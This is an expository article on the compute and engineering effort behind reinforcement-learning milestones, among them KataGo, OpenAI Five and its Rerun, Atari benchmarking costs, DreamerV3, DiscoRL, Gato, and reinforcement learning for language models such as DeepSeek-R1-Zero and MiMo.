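KataGo is much better evidence that the compute needed for Go fell. Wu, at the trading firm Jane Street, trained it from random play on about 27 Nvidia V100 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. It played 4.2 million games during training. Facebook had trained ELF OpenGo, a replica of AlphaZero, on 2,000 V100s for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo beat ELF in all three of their 400-game matches, winning 60% to 64% of the games.

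KataGo's 50-fold saving is relative to ELF. AlphaZero ran on different chips and never played KataGo, so comparing those two is harder. Lyzhov's assumptions of 100 trillion operations a second per chip and 33% utilization give a chip-time estimate of about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP for KataGo. The operation count for AlphaZero is nearly 30 times higher, but the two systems may differ in playing strength.

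Wu measured how much each technique helped by removing it from a two-day run and estimating how much longer the full version would have taken to train without it.

| Technique | Training time without it |
|---|---|
| Predicting who will own each point and the final score | 1.65 times |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Go-specific inputs, such as which stones a player can capture | 1.55 times |
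| Mixing fast and full searches | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then removing the bad ones from the training target | 1.25 times |

KataGo mixes fast and full searches to meet two conflicting needs in self-play. The network learns its value estimate from who won, and each game gives only one result, so it benefits from many quick games. It learns its move probabilities from the search, which must be deep enough to improve on the network's initial probabilities. KataGo runs a full search of up to 1,000 simulations on a quarter of its moves and a fast search of 200 on the rest, and it trains only on positions with a full search. This averages 400 simulations a move, so it can play 2.5 times as many games as it could with full searches throughout.

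Predicting the final owner of each point gives the network more detailed feedback than the result alone. If a player loses because of a misjudged corner, the final ownership shows where the mistake was. A similar idea helped SPR and EfficientZero on Atari.

The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that the short tests understated the benefits of several techniques, which were still growing when the tests ended. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from engineering. KataGo also began with a small network and switched to larger ones during training, so its early games took much less compute.

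Techniques specific to Go (ownership, scores and the special inputs) account for a factor of about 2.6 of the gains, and more general techniques for about 3.6. The general techniques may still need adjusting for other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions that the best balance between finishing more games and searching more positions may differ between Go and chess.

KataGo's developers later used much more compute to make it stronger. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), its newer networks had trained for over 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days, about 30 times as many as the original but only slightly more than half of ELF's total.

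### One group's gains and a field's rate of progress

Hernandez and Brown warn that their figures for Go and Dota are not comparable with their 16-month doubling time for image recognition, which reflects the work of many groups. The Dota figure comes from a rerun of OpenAI Five that needed one-fifth of the compute. The Go and Dota figures each rest on two results from one laboratory, as does the comparison between Agent57 and MEME, so they leave out any slow period that follows.

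A team improving its own system also knows which settings worked and which ideas failed, lessons that other groups may take years to learn. The estimated halving time also depends on which paper is used to date the claimed eightfold saving. The first AlphaZero paper appeared only two months after the AlphaGo Zero paper, so using its date would shorten the halving time from four months to about three weeks.

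KataGo avoids part of this problem because an outsider achieved the saving with public methods and tested the program directly against ELF. But ELF was built to reproduce AlphaZero, not to train with little compute, so the 50-fold difference partly reflects different goals. Measuring a field-wide rate of efficiency improvement for Go would require a series of independent programs, all trained to the same strength, over several years.

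## How much engineering effort did the milestones take?

OpenAI spent ten months training the Dota 2 agent that beat the world champions. It then trained a stronger one from scratch in under two months, with about a fifth of the compute. The difference is a rough measure of the extra time and compute OpenAI used while working out how to build the system. Few other milestones have a second run like this, so estimates of their engineering effort depend on indirect evidence, such as the number of authors or the hand-designed parts.

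### Proxies for effort

Papers report the frames and chips used but rarely the hours worked, and they leave out most abandoned ideas. Effort also has no standard unit like the FLOP, since an experienced engineer may solve in a day what takes someone else a month.

The engineering effort behind OpenAI Five is unusually well documented. Berner and colleagues list 25 authors and name 14 of them as the main developers of the five-player system. If those 14 had worked on it full time for the ten months of training, they would have spent about 12 person-years. This estimate excludes work on the team's earlier one-on-one Dota bot and help from cloud providers and the game's publisher.

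| System | Authors | Known duration | Known tuning | Examples of parts designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 7 (2013), 19 (2015) | 14 months between the two papers | Informal search on five games | Image preprocessing, holding each action for four frames |
| AlphaStar | 42 | 44 days for the final training run | – | Network structure for the game's data, use of statistics from human games |
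| OpenAI Five | 25 | 10 months, with 180 days of training | Many changes during the run | Rewards, item purchases, choice of hero abilities |
| Agent57 | 7 | Published 18 months after R2D2, which it extends | – | 32 pairs of novelty weight and discount factor |
| Gato | 20 | – | – | A common format for images, text and actions |

*A dash means there is no comparable figure.*

Author counts are a poor guide to effort. Agent57 has only seven authors because it builds on R2D2 and Never Give Up, which other people helped develop. Wu wrote the KataGo paper alone, and KataGo beat a program that Facebook had trained on 2,000 GPUs.

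The number of hand-designed parts can also be a misleading measure of engineering effort. OpenAI Five received 21 kinds of reward and penalty, including +5 for winning, −1 when a hero died and 0.006 for each unit of gold. Some were probably unnecessary, since a penalty for leaving an assigned area of the map made little difference in a later test. In another test, an agent rewarded only for winning or losing still learned to beat a hand-coded bot, though much more slowly.

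Scripting part of an agent's behavior by hand can also save work. OpenAI Five followed fixed scripts to buy items and to control the courier that delivers them. Letting the network make these decisions would have taken more engineering and risked destabilizing training, and the team saw no need once the agent was superhuman.

### Changing OpenAI Five while it trained

The run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. During that time the team kept improving the training method and adding game features, and Valve, the publisher, kept changing the game. The team switched to one new version only eight days before the match against the champions. Restarting after every change would have been too slow, so the team developed "surgery", a way to alter the network while keeping most of what it had learned. The team performed more than 20 successful surgeries, about one every two weeks.

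The simplest kind adds units to a layer without changing the network's output. Suppose two units output 3 and 5, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 1 and adds the results, giving 11. A third unit with random input weights might output 0.7. If the weight connecting it to the next layer starts at zero, the total is still 11. Training can later change that weight if the new unit proves useful. The same method works for new observations, whose weights start at zero so that they have no effect at first.

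The team could not use this method when it doubled the network's memory layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units, which raised the total from 44 million weights to 157 million. Each unit's output feeds back into the whole layer at the next step, so the new units would affect the old ones. If all the new weights were zero, the new units would stay identical to each other. The team used small random weights instead, choosing the largest scale that did not noticeably weaken the agent.

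The team had to introduce new actions gradually. When they first let the network control "buyback", which brings a dead hero back into the game for a price, it used buyback worse than the old script had. The agent then began adapting its whole strategy to games in which both sides misused buyback. The team solved this by making such changes in only a few games at first, then slowly extending them to all games. If the agent's skill fell, they went back and tried again more slowly.

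Surgery could not easily remove parts of the network, so obsolete inputs stayed in it with fixed values. One team member found by accident that setting 128 leftover parameters to zero made the agent win about 55% of games against the unaltered version, and the team never found out why.

Much of the remaining work went into the flow of data between machines. At first, each machine played a whole game before sending its data for training. By then the data could be several hours old, and it was often useless or harmful. In the final system, machines sent data after every 30 seconds or so of play. In tests, even a few minutes' extra delay slowed learning considerably. Each test ran for about a week with 64 GPUs for learning and 64 for choosing actions, or roughly 900 GPU-days.

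The team also adjusted settings by hand during the main run. Before a tournament in August 2018, they repeatedly changed the learning rate in the hope of a last-minute improvement, and the agent lost both its games. According to OpenAI, most of the project's compute was by then going into this one agent, so the team could increase the scale only by training for longer. The final version won 99.9% of its games against the August version.

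### What the rerun saved

After the match, the team trained a new agent, called Rerun, with the final network design and game version.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 June 2018 – 22 April 2019 | 18 May – 12 July 2019 |
| Training time | 180 days | 55 days |
| GPUs for learning | 480–1,536 | 512 |
| Surgeries | More than 20 | None |
| Learning compute (petaflop/s-days) | 770 by the championship match, 820 by the end | 150 |

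The paper's main text gives 12 June as the end date of Rerun, but the July date in the appendix fits the stated length of two months.

Rerun trained for 31% as long as OpenAI Five had by the championship match and used 5.1 times less compute. By the end of training, it won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so it must have matched that agent's skill with even less compute. OpenAI Five, which had gone through surgery, had levelled off at a lower skill, which suggests that the repeated alterations did lasting harm.

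If OpenAI had published only Rerun's figure, readers would have underestimated the learning compute behind the first success by a factor of at least five. Learning accounted for about 30% of the cost of OpenAI Five's training run, so the whole run cost as much as about 2,600 petaflop/s-days of learning (770 / 0.3), or 17 times Rerun's figure. This estimate excludes side experiments and the team's salaries.

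These multipliers come from one project and may not apply to others. Hernandez and Brown point out that some of the extra compute went into adapting to changes in Dota, which would not happen with a fixed benchmark such as Atari. They also note that development compute can rise or fall relative to the final run. Methods that work under many settings need fewer trial runs, while automated searches for a better network design need more.

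Surgery also affects comparisons with other milestones. OpenAI Five's 770 petaflop/s-days include compute used during months of development. Most projects would have restarted before the final run and left that earlier compute out of their totals. Rerun's 150 petaflop/s-days, or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is therefore the better figure to compare with the final runs of AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero.

Surgery probably saved compute overall. Training a new agent to full strength after each of 20 changes would have taken 40 months at Rerun's pace and about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, nearly four times the compute OpenAI Five used. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they would have made fewer changes without surgery.

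### The cost of a full comparison

On Atari, testing a finished algorithm can be a large project in itself. Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, estimated what it takes to evaluate Rainbow properly:

57 games × 5 runs × 120 hours = 34,200 GPU-hours

That is almost four years on one GPU, without any tuning. Rainbow's developers also tested six versions, each with one part removed. Five runs per game for the full agent and these six versions would take about 240,000 GPU-hours.

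The training time in this calculation is uncertain. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, put it at ten days per game instead of five, which would double the total. They estimate that a single run of Agent57 on every game takes 21,375 GPU-hours and costs $31,000 to $110,000 on cloud hardware. If each environment step covers four frames instead of one, the time and cost fall to a quarter of these figures.

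Few groups can afford the compute for full Atari experiments. Aitchison and colleagues found 17 algorithms with full Atari results on a public leaderboard, and only one came from outside Google and DeepMind. Obando-Ceron and Castro found that one suitable GPU cost about $6,000, or about 20 months' pay at the average minimum wage in South America.

They then repeated the Rainbow study on much smaller tasks, such as balancing a pole and playing miniature versions of five Atari games. Each of the simplest tasks took less than two hours on an ordinary processor, so they could run each experiment 100 times. As in the original study, combining all six parts worked best overall. But distributional learning sometimes hurt performance when added to DQN alone, which the original study had not found. Replacing DQN's usual error measure with the plain squared error greatly improved its performance, sometimes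 beyond that of the full Rainbow. Small tests like these can reveal a poor default setting before a full run, but they cannot show how well an algorithm performs on the harder Atari games.

Better training methods have also reduced the compute needed. The agent in *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* takes 7.5 hours to train on one game with a single GPU. At that speed, five runs on each of 57 games would take about 2,100 GPU-hours, one-sixteenth of the estimate for the original Rainbow.

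### Five games instead of 57

Aitchison and colleagues looked for a small set of games whose scores would predict an algorithm's median over all 57. They worked from the published results of 62 algorithms:

1. They converted each human-normalized score to a logarithm, log₁₀(1 + score in percent), with negative scores set to zero. A score of 99% becomes 2 and a score of 999% becomes 3, so a few huge scores cannot dominate.
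2. For every possible set of five games, they fitted a weighted sum of the five values to the logarithm of the median. They left out Surround, which had too few results, so there were about 3.8 million sets to try.
3. They tested each formula on algorithms held back from the fit and kept the set with the smallest error.

The search took about an hour on a 12-core computer. It selected Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert, which together predict the median to within about 10%. The choice of games matters more than their number, since using Name This Game alone gives an error of 27%, while using the seven games in the original DQN paper gives an error of 39%.

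Five runs of Rainbow on these games take 3,000 GPU-hours instead of 34,200. With the faster version of Rainbow, the same test takes under 190 GPU-hours, or about eight days on one GPU.

Aitchison and colleagues also tested Atari-5 on results from a paper they had not used to fit it. Atari-5's estimates for four algorithms were 13% to 26% too low, perhaps because that paper's test conditions differed. Scoring each algorithm relative to Rainbow reduced the errors to below 10%, although two closely matched algorithms swapped ranks. Atari-5 scores are therefore safer to compare with each other than with published medians.

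The set predicts scores on hard exploration games poorly, so it would miss much of what made Agent57 a milestone. The correlations found among older algorithms also may not hold for a new kind of algorithm.

### One setting for many tasks

An algorithm that works well on Atari often needs extensive tuning before it can control a robot, partly because rewards differ in size and frequency. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) tried to eliminate this tuning. Their agent, DreamerV3, used the same settings on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari, simulated robots and Minecraft. It trained a separate network for each task on a single A100 GPU and outperformed methods designed for particular groups.

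Several techniques make the fixed settings work. One compresses large numbers with a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

A value of 1 becomes 0.69, 1,000 becomes 6.9 and −1,000 becomes −6.9. This lets the network handle very different scales without large values causing huge updates. To predict rewards and returns, it assigns probabilities to a fixed range of possible values, so the size of an update does not depend on the size of the reward.

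DreamerV3 also gets a small bonus for varying its actions, which encourages it to explore. That bonus would be negligible in a game with huge scores, so the program divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles. It does this only when the gap is greater than 1, because scaling up very small returns would amplify noise and could stop the agent from exploring.

With these settings, DreamerV3 became the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a prepared sequence of easier tasks. Larger versions of the network scored higher and needed less experience, so users can improve results by enlarging the network, without retuning.

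DreamerV3 greatly reduces the effort of applying reinforcement learning to a new task, but finding its settings took a lot of work. It is the third version of the algorithm, and Hafner and colleagues describe several standard techniques for which they could not find settings that worked on every task. People who use DreamerV3 benefit from that work without repeating it, much as Rerun benefited from the work on OpenAI Five.

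### Learning rules found by search

Machines can also take over part of the design work. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe DiscoRL, a learning rule that a program found by trial and error. In DQN, researchers wrote the formula that tells the network how to change after each batch of samples. In DiscoRL, a second neural network, the meta-network, does that job. The search works as follows:

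1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its instructions are useless.
2. Hundreds of agents play different games in parallel, and all of them learn by following the meta-network's instructions.
3. The program measures how well the agents perform and calculates which changes to the meta-network would have made them learn better.
4. It makes those changes and repeats the process.

After the search, new agents can use the finished rule on other tasks. The agents also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody specified in advance, and some of these turned out to anticipate large rewards.

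Disco57, the rule found on the 57 Atari games, reached an interquartile mean of 1,386% on them, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The search used those same games, so this is not an independent test. The rule also performed well on games the search had not used, which is better evidence. A second rule, Disco103, was found on a larger and more varied set of environments and was stronger still.

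According to the same notes, the search for Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 TPU cores, and the search for Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048. At about 52 trillion operations a second per core and 33% utilization, the searches used roughly 4 × 10^21 and 8 × 10^21 FLOP. The Disco57 search used about a third of Rerun's learning compute and nearly 200,000 times what the 2015 DQN used to learn one game.

The more training runs use Disco57, the less compute the search for it adds to each. Spread over 1,000 later runs, the search adds 4 × 10^18 FLOP per run. That is negligible for a run the size of Rerun, but still about 180 times the compute of a run the size of DQN's.

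DiscoRL also took considerable human effort. The team built software to coordinate hundreds of agents, made every part of it exactly repeatable so that a search could resume after a failure, and developed new ways to fit the calculations into memory. Other kinds of search might need less work. There had been very little research on which kind works best, so Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several, including evolution and code written by language models, in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

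### AI agents as engineers

AI agents based on language models can now write and test learning algorithms. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests them on algorithm design, and the related Agent² RL-Bench tests whether they can set up reinforcement learning for other language models. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) studies the methods that widely used coding agents produce. It notes that most benchmarks measure whether agents complete a task and how well the result performs, which reveals little about the algorithms they chose.

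Scores of that kind also cannot be converted into engineering time saved. Measuring the savings directly would require having people and AI agents build the same system, such as an Atari agent that reaches a fixed score, and recording the working hours and compute each used. The compute would have to include failed attempts and running the AI agents themselves, since an agent could save a month of work by using more compute to launch thousands of trial runs.

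## What does one agent for many tasks cost to train?

Most of the agents described so far learned each game with a separate network. Gato, which DeepMind presented in May 2022, uses one network with one set of weights for 604 tasks. Training it took about 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly one-sixtieth of the longest AlphaGo Zero run, excluding the compute used to train the specialist agents it imitated. Language models trained by reinforcement learning are now the main multi-task agents, and compute figures for their reinforcement learning likewise exclude pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from 2025, pretraining on text took about 27 times as much compute as reinforcement learning.

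### One sequence for every task

Gato is a transformer, a network that reads a sequence of tokens, usually words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) converted all of Gato's observations and actions into a sequence of tokens.

| Data | Conversion | Token numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Split into words and parts of words | 0–31,999 |
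| Images | Cut into patches of 16 × 16 pixels; a small network turns each patch into a list of numbers | – |
| Button presses | Kept as whole numbers | 0–1,023 |
| Joint positions and forces | Rescaled to between −1 and 1, then sorted into 1,024 equal bins | 32,000–33,023 |

A joint force of 0.5 on the rescaled range lies three-quarters of the way from −1 to 1, so it falls into bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. In an Atari game, each step adds the patches of the screen image to the sequence, followed by a separator and the button press.

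During training, Gato predicts the next token in recorded sequences, but only its errors on text and actions count, not errors on images or joint readings. When Gato plays, a program feeds the latest observation to the network, which produces an action one token at a time. The program then turns those tokens into a button press or a movement.

Gato has to infer its task from context, because token 3 may be a button press or part of a word, and dozens of tasks use the same simulated robot arm. Reed and colleagues began a quarter of the training sequences with part of another episode of the same task. In tests, they normally began with a successful demonstration.

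Gato scored above 50% on over 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of the specialist agent that supplied the data for that task. The 604 apparently include eight collections of text and images, because the paper lists only 596 control tasks.

| Group of tasks | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 51 | Average human score or better on 23, more than twice the human score on 11 |
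| BabyAI (following written instructions in a grid world) | 46 | Over 80% of the specialist's score on all but three |
| Meta-World (a simulated robot arm) | 45 | Over 50% on 44, over 80% on 35 |
| DM Control Suite (simulated bodies) | 30 | Over 50% on 21, over 80% on 18 |

Gato also stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes with a real robot arm about as well as an agent trained only for stacking.

### Gato's training compute

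For a transformer, each weight takes part in about one multiply-add per token. The usual factors of 2 and 3 then give a simple operation count:

compute = 6 × weights × tokens

Gato has 1.2 billion weights. It trained for a million updates, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 524 billion tokens in all:

6 × 1.2 billion × 524 billion ≈ 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP

The reported hardware supports this estimate. Training took about four days on 256 third-generation TPUs, each with a peak speed of about 123 trillion operations a second. At full speed, they would have performed 1.1 × 10^22 operations in that time. The estimate is 35% of that, within the 30–50% utilization that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs.

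The total averages about 6 × 10^18 FLOP for each of the 604 tasks, or 280 times what the 2015 DQN used to learn one game. Sharing a network across tasks produced a single agent that can switch between them, but that agent needs a much larger network than DQN's. Reed and colleagues could have made Gato larger still, but they kept it small enough to control a robot in real time.

Gato's training was also spread very unevenly across its data. The main set of 51 Atari games made up 9.5% of the training sequences, or about 50 billion tokens, but the recordings of those games contain only 1.26 billion, so Gato trained on them about 40 times over. The largest collection, which covers simulated bodies, contains 791 billion tokens, and Gato trained on about 2% of it. The size of the full dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much experience Gato used on any particular task.

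### The teachers' experience

Gato learned to copy actions from 63 million recorded episodes and received no reward during training. Most of the episodes came from specialist agents trained with reinforcement learning. Reed and colleagues recorded part of each specialist's experience and found it effective to keep only episodes that scored at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained level. Gato's sample and compute totals therefore exclude the many failed attempts the specialists made before they reached that level.

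An agent that supplies recorded training data may have learned from far more experience than it recorded. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained one world model on 26 Atari games with 100,000 recorded steps from each. The agent that supplied the recordings had learned from hundreds of millions of interactions, so counting only the recordings would understate the experience behind the result by a factor of more than 1,000.

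Gato's Atari recordings contain 63,400 episodes, or about 1,240 per game. If each of the 51 specialist agents trained for the standard 200 million frames, together they played more than five years of game time.

The compute needed to train the teachers depends on the kind of agent. If each of the 51 Atari teachers had used as much as the 2015 DQN, together they would have needed 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP, or 0.03% of Gato's total. MuZero used 20 TPU-days per game. At that rate, the teachers would have taken 1,020 TPU-days, about as many as Gato itself (256 TPUs for four days). Including the Atari teachers could therefore add almost nothing to Gato's training compute or double it, and Gato had hundreds of other tasks.

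Once teachers exist, other projects can reuse them. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) introduced JAT, an open counterpart to Gato, and published its recordings and teachers. JAT has less than a sixth as many weights as Gato. It trained on eight V100 GPUs for nine days (72 GPU-days) and beat the average human on 21 of 57 Atari games.

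JAT averaged 31.1% of its teachers' scores on Atari and Gato averaged 30.9%, but they had different teachers. JAT's teacher scored about 3,700 points on Asterix, whereas R2D2 had scored 999,000. A student can get a high percentage without playing well if its teacher is weak. Gallouédec and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison.

Weak teachers also limit what an imitator can learn, because an agent that only copies usually can't do much better than its teacher, though one that learns from rewards can. Reed and colleagues trained a second network of Gato's size on the 51 Atari games alone. It beat the average human on 44 of them, and on the other seven its teachers had also scored below the average human.

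### Learning many games at once

An agent can also learn many tasks without teachers. The main difficulty is that different tasks can require conflicting changes to the same weights. Suppose one game's update would raise a weight by 3 and another's would lower it by 2. The combined update raises it by 1, so the agent improves more slowly at the first game and gets worse at the second.

A world model that learns 26 games also has to predict 26 kinds of screen, and it may confuse them. In *Mixture-of-World Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained STORM, one of the transformer agents from the Atari 100k test, on all 26 games together. Some of the sequences its world model generated mixed up the games, which makes them poor training data for the agent.

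Their own agent, MoW, shares some parts of the network and keeps others separate:

1. During a short warm-up, the program compares how each game would change the weights, and it groups games that call for similar changes. Each group gets its own image encoder and its own reward predictor.
2. Several transformers learn to predict what happens next. A router picks a few of them for each game, and their outputs go into one more transformer that all the games share.
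3. The model also has to identify the game it is predicting, which discourages it from mixing games up.
4. The program rescales each game's error so that games with large errors do not dominate the shared weights.

The rescaling turns an average error L into 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/L)). An error of 100 becomes 0.99 and an error of 0.1 becomes 0.27, so a thousandfold difference shrinks to less than fourfold.

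MoW reached a mean human-normalized score of 110.4% on the 26 games, against 114.2% for 26 separate STORM agents, and used half as many weights as those agents combined. That is a good result for a single agent, although a few games can dominate a mean. MoW needed as much experience as the separate agents, because the Atari 100k limit applies to each game. Either way, 26 games take 2.6 million steps, or about two days of play.

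### When sharing helps

Kim found a clearer benefit from sharing. Enlarging a world model trained on a single game improved predictions for some games and worsened them for others, because a large model can overfit to 100,000 steps. Enlarging a model trained on all 26 games improved predictions for every game once the model was big enough to fit its training data closely, apparently because the other games prevented overfitting. Agents trained inside these models reached a median of 77% of the original expert's score. This is not comparable with ordinary Atari 100k results, because the models learned from recordings of an agent that already played well.

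What an agent has learned can also carry over to new tasks, but not reliably. Reed and colleagues withheld four tasks from a smaller version of Gato and then trained it briefly on demonstrations of each. To see which earlier data had helped, they repeated the test with versions that had trained on less:

- On balancing a pole and on assembling parts with a robot arm, the version trained on everything did best. Training only on images and text gave no benefit on the pole task or made results worse.
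- On collecting apples in a 3D world, data from that world alone was enough to approach the maximum score. Ordinary images and text helped as well, perhaps because the world looks fairly natural.
- On Atari Boxing, a network with random initial weights seemed to do better than any pretrained version. Reed and colleagues suspect that the game looks too different from the rest of the data.

The largest gain came on a real robot. Gato had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones, and Reed and colleagues then trained it to stack blue on green using 500 demonstrations, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes to record. It succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations succeeded in 0.5%. The new task used the same arm and the same kind of movement, so most of what Gato had learned still applied.

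An agent may fail to learn similar tasks if it cannot tell them apart. All the Meta-World tasks have the same observations and actions, and JAT receives no demonstration showing which task it faces. JAT reached expert level on many of them but never learned others, such as basketball. Gallouédec and colleagues suspected that this ambiguity caused the failures but had not confirmed it.

It is hard to tell how much interference between tasks hurt Gato's performance on Atari. A network with the same number of weights, trained only on Atari, reached human level on 44 games, while Gato reached it on 23. But Atari made up only about a tenth of Gato's training, so the gap may reflect less practice as well as interference.

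### How pretraining replaces exploration

In reinforcement learning for language models, each solution the model writes is an episode. The model receives a problem, writes a solution token by token and gets a reward at the end, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A model with random weights would almost never earn the reward. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Gato, the chance of writing one particular ten-token answer at random is about 1 in 10^45. For ten Atari actions, the chance is 1 in 3.6 trillion, which was already too low for random exploration to work in Montezuma's Revenge.

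Pretraining largely removes the need to search for a first reward, which took Agent57 billions of frames in the hardest games. A model that has learned to predict vast amounts of human text already writes plausible solutions, and some of them are correct. Reinforcement learning then makes solutions like the correct ones more likely.

GRPO, a common training method, has the model write a group of solutions to each problem and compares each solution's reward with the group's average. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct solution counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25, before rescaling. The update then makes the correct solutions more likely. If all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

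If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 30%, 16 attempts include a success 99.7% of the time. When p is 1%, 16 attempts include a success only 15% of the time, and 512 attempts raise the chance to 99%. If p is zero, more attempts do not help, so pretraining has to give the model at least a small chance of success.

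Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide a fixed budget of attempts:

total attempts = problems per update × attempts per problem × number of updates

Researchers compared problems that a model solved in 30–60% of attempts with problems that it solved in at most about 6%. For both kinds, the best number of attempts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off. With fewer attempts per problem, the model improved quickly at first but plateaued sooner. In one setup, the best number stayed at 512, although the researchers tried up to 2,048.

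The extra attempts made the model more consistent on easy problems and turned up rare correct solutions on hard ones. They also reduced interference between problems, which multi-game agents face too. The number of different problems per update mattered much less.

### The ScaleRL curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that the share of problems a language model solves follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases:

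R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share solved after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share solved at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Two hypothetical training recipes show why the ceiling matters. Both start at 20% and have B = 1. Recipe X has a ceiling of 50% and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, while recipe Y has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours.

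| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **35%** | 28% |
| 4,000 | **44%** | 40% |
| 16,000 | 48% | **52%** |
| 100,000 | 50% | **58%** |

Recipe X is better up to 8,000 GPU-hours and worse after that. Khatri and colleagues saw the same pattern among real recipes, so comparing raw scores from small runs is misleading. Fitting the full curve to data from early in training can show that a slower recipe has a higher ceiling.

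*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments on how design choices affect performance as training compute grows. Most choices, such as how to average errors over a batch or how to order the problems, mainly changed how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling, but a few raised the ceiling. Computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61% by reducing a mismatch between the software that writes solutions and the software that trains on them, which calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token.

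The final recipe, ScaleRL, combines the best choices. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-weight model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000.

These extrapolations cover a factor of two to three, much less than the factor of one hundred that Zheng and colleagues tried on StarPilot and Craftax. Each fit also holds only for one model and one set of training problems. The test problems in the main experiments came from the same mathematics collection as the training problems, so the curve does not predict how well a model will do on a different kind of task.

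### What reinforcement learning adds to the bill

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Khatri and colleagues report that this was 3.75% of the pretraining compute, which implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining. If each chip has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second and runs at 30% utilization, the reinforcement learning used 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the compute of AlphaGo Zero's long run. Utilization is often low while a model generates solutions, so the true figure may be lower.

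The share has probably grown since. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4.

In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi reports spending $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

| Part of the work | Share | Approximate cost |
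|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (the model attempts tasks) | 43.8% | $1.14 million |
| Training on the results | 43.5% | $1.13 million |
| Grading the attempts | 12.7% | $0.33 million |

Dota calculates its own score, so training OpenAI Five required no grading. Automatic tests for a programming task show only whether a solution passes. Xiaomi therefore also uses AI graders to compare the 16 attempts at each task, so that training favors the better of two passing solutions and discourages wasted steps.

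Each update uses 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts in total. An attempt averages 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, so each update uses about 3 billion tokens. The model uses 42 billion of its weights for each token. The training part of one update therefore takes 7 to 9 × 10^20 FLOP by the same formula as for Gato, roughly a fifth of the compute for Gato's entire training.

Over the run, the model's score on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The score of the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash rose from 48.7 to 65.7, at a cost of $0.9 million.

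The $2.6 million excludes the earlier training that the reinforcement learning built on. MiMo-V2.6-Pro had already trained on 30 trillion tokens of text, images and audio, which took about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2,000 times Gato's total. Xiaomi then added a "mid-training" stage with many recordings of agents at work, to give the model a wider range of approaches to try during reinforcement learning. Those recordings played the same role as the specialists' episodes did for Gato, and the count again excludes the experience needed to produce them.

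### Actions needed on unfamiliar games

An Atari 100k agent takes 100,000 actions to learn each new game. A language model can sometimes learn a simple game in a few dozen actions, because it can reason about its earlier observations without changing its weights.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests this ability with turn-based puzzle games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines action efficiency as the number of actions a player needs to solve a new game. According to *Schema* (2026), the score combines the levels completed with the number of actions relative to a human baseline. Later levels count for more, and the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline on a level earns a quarter of the credit.

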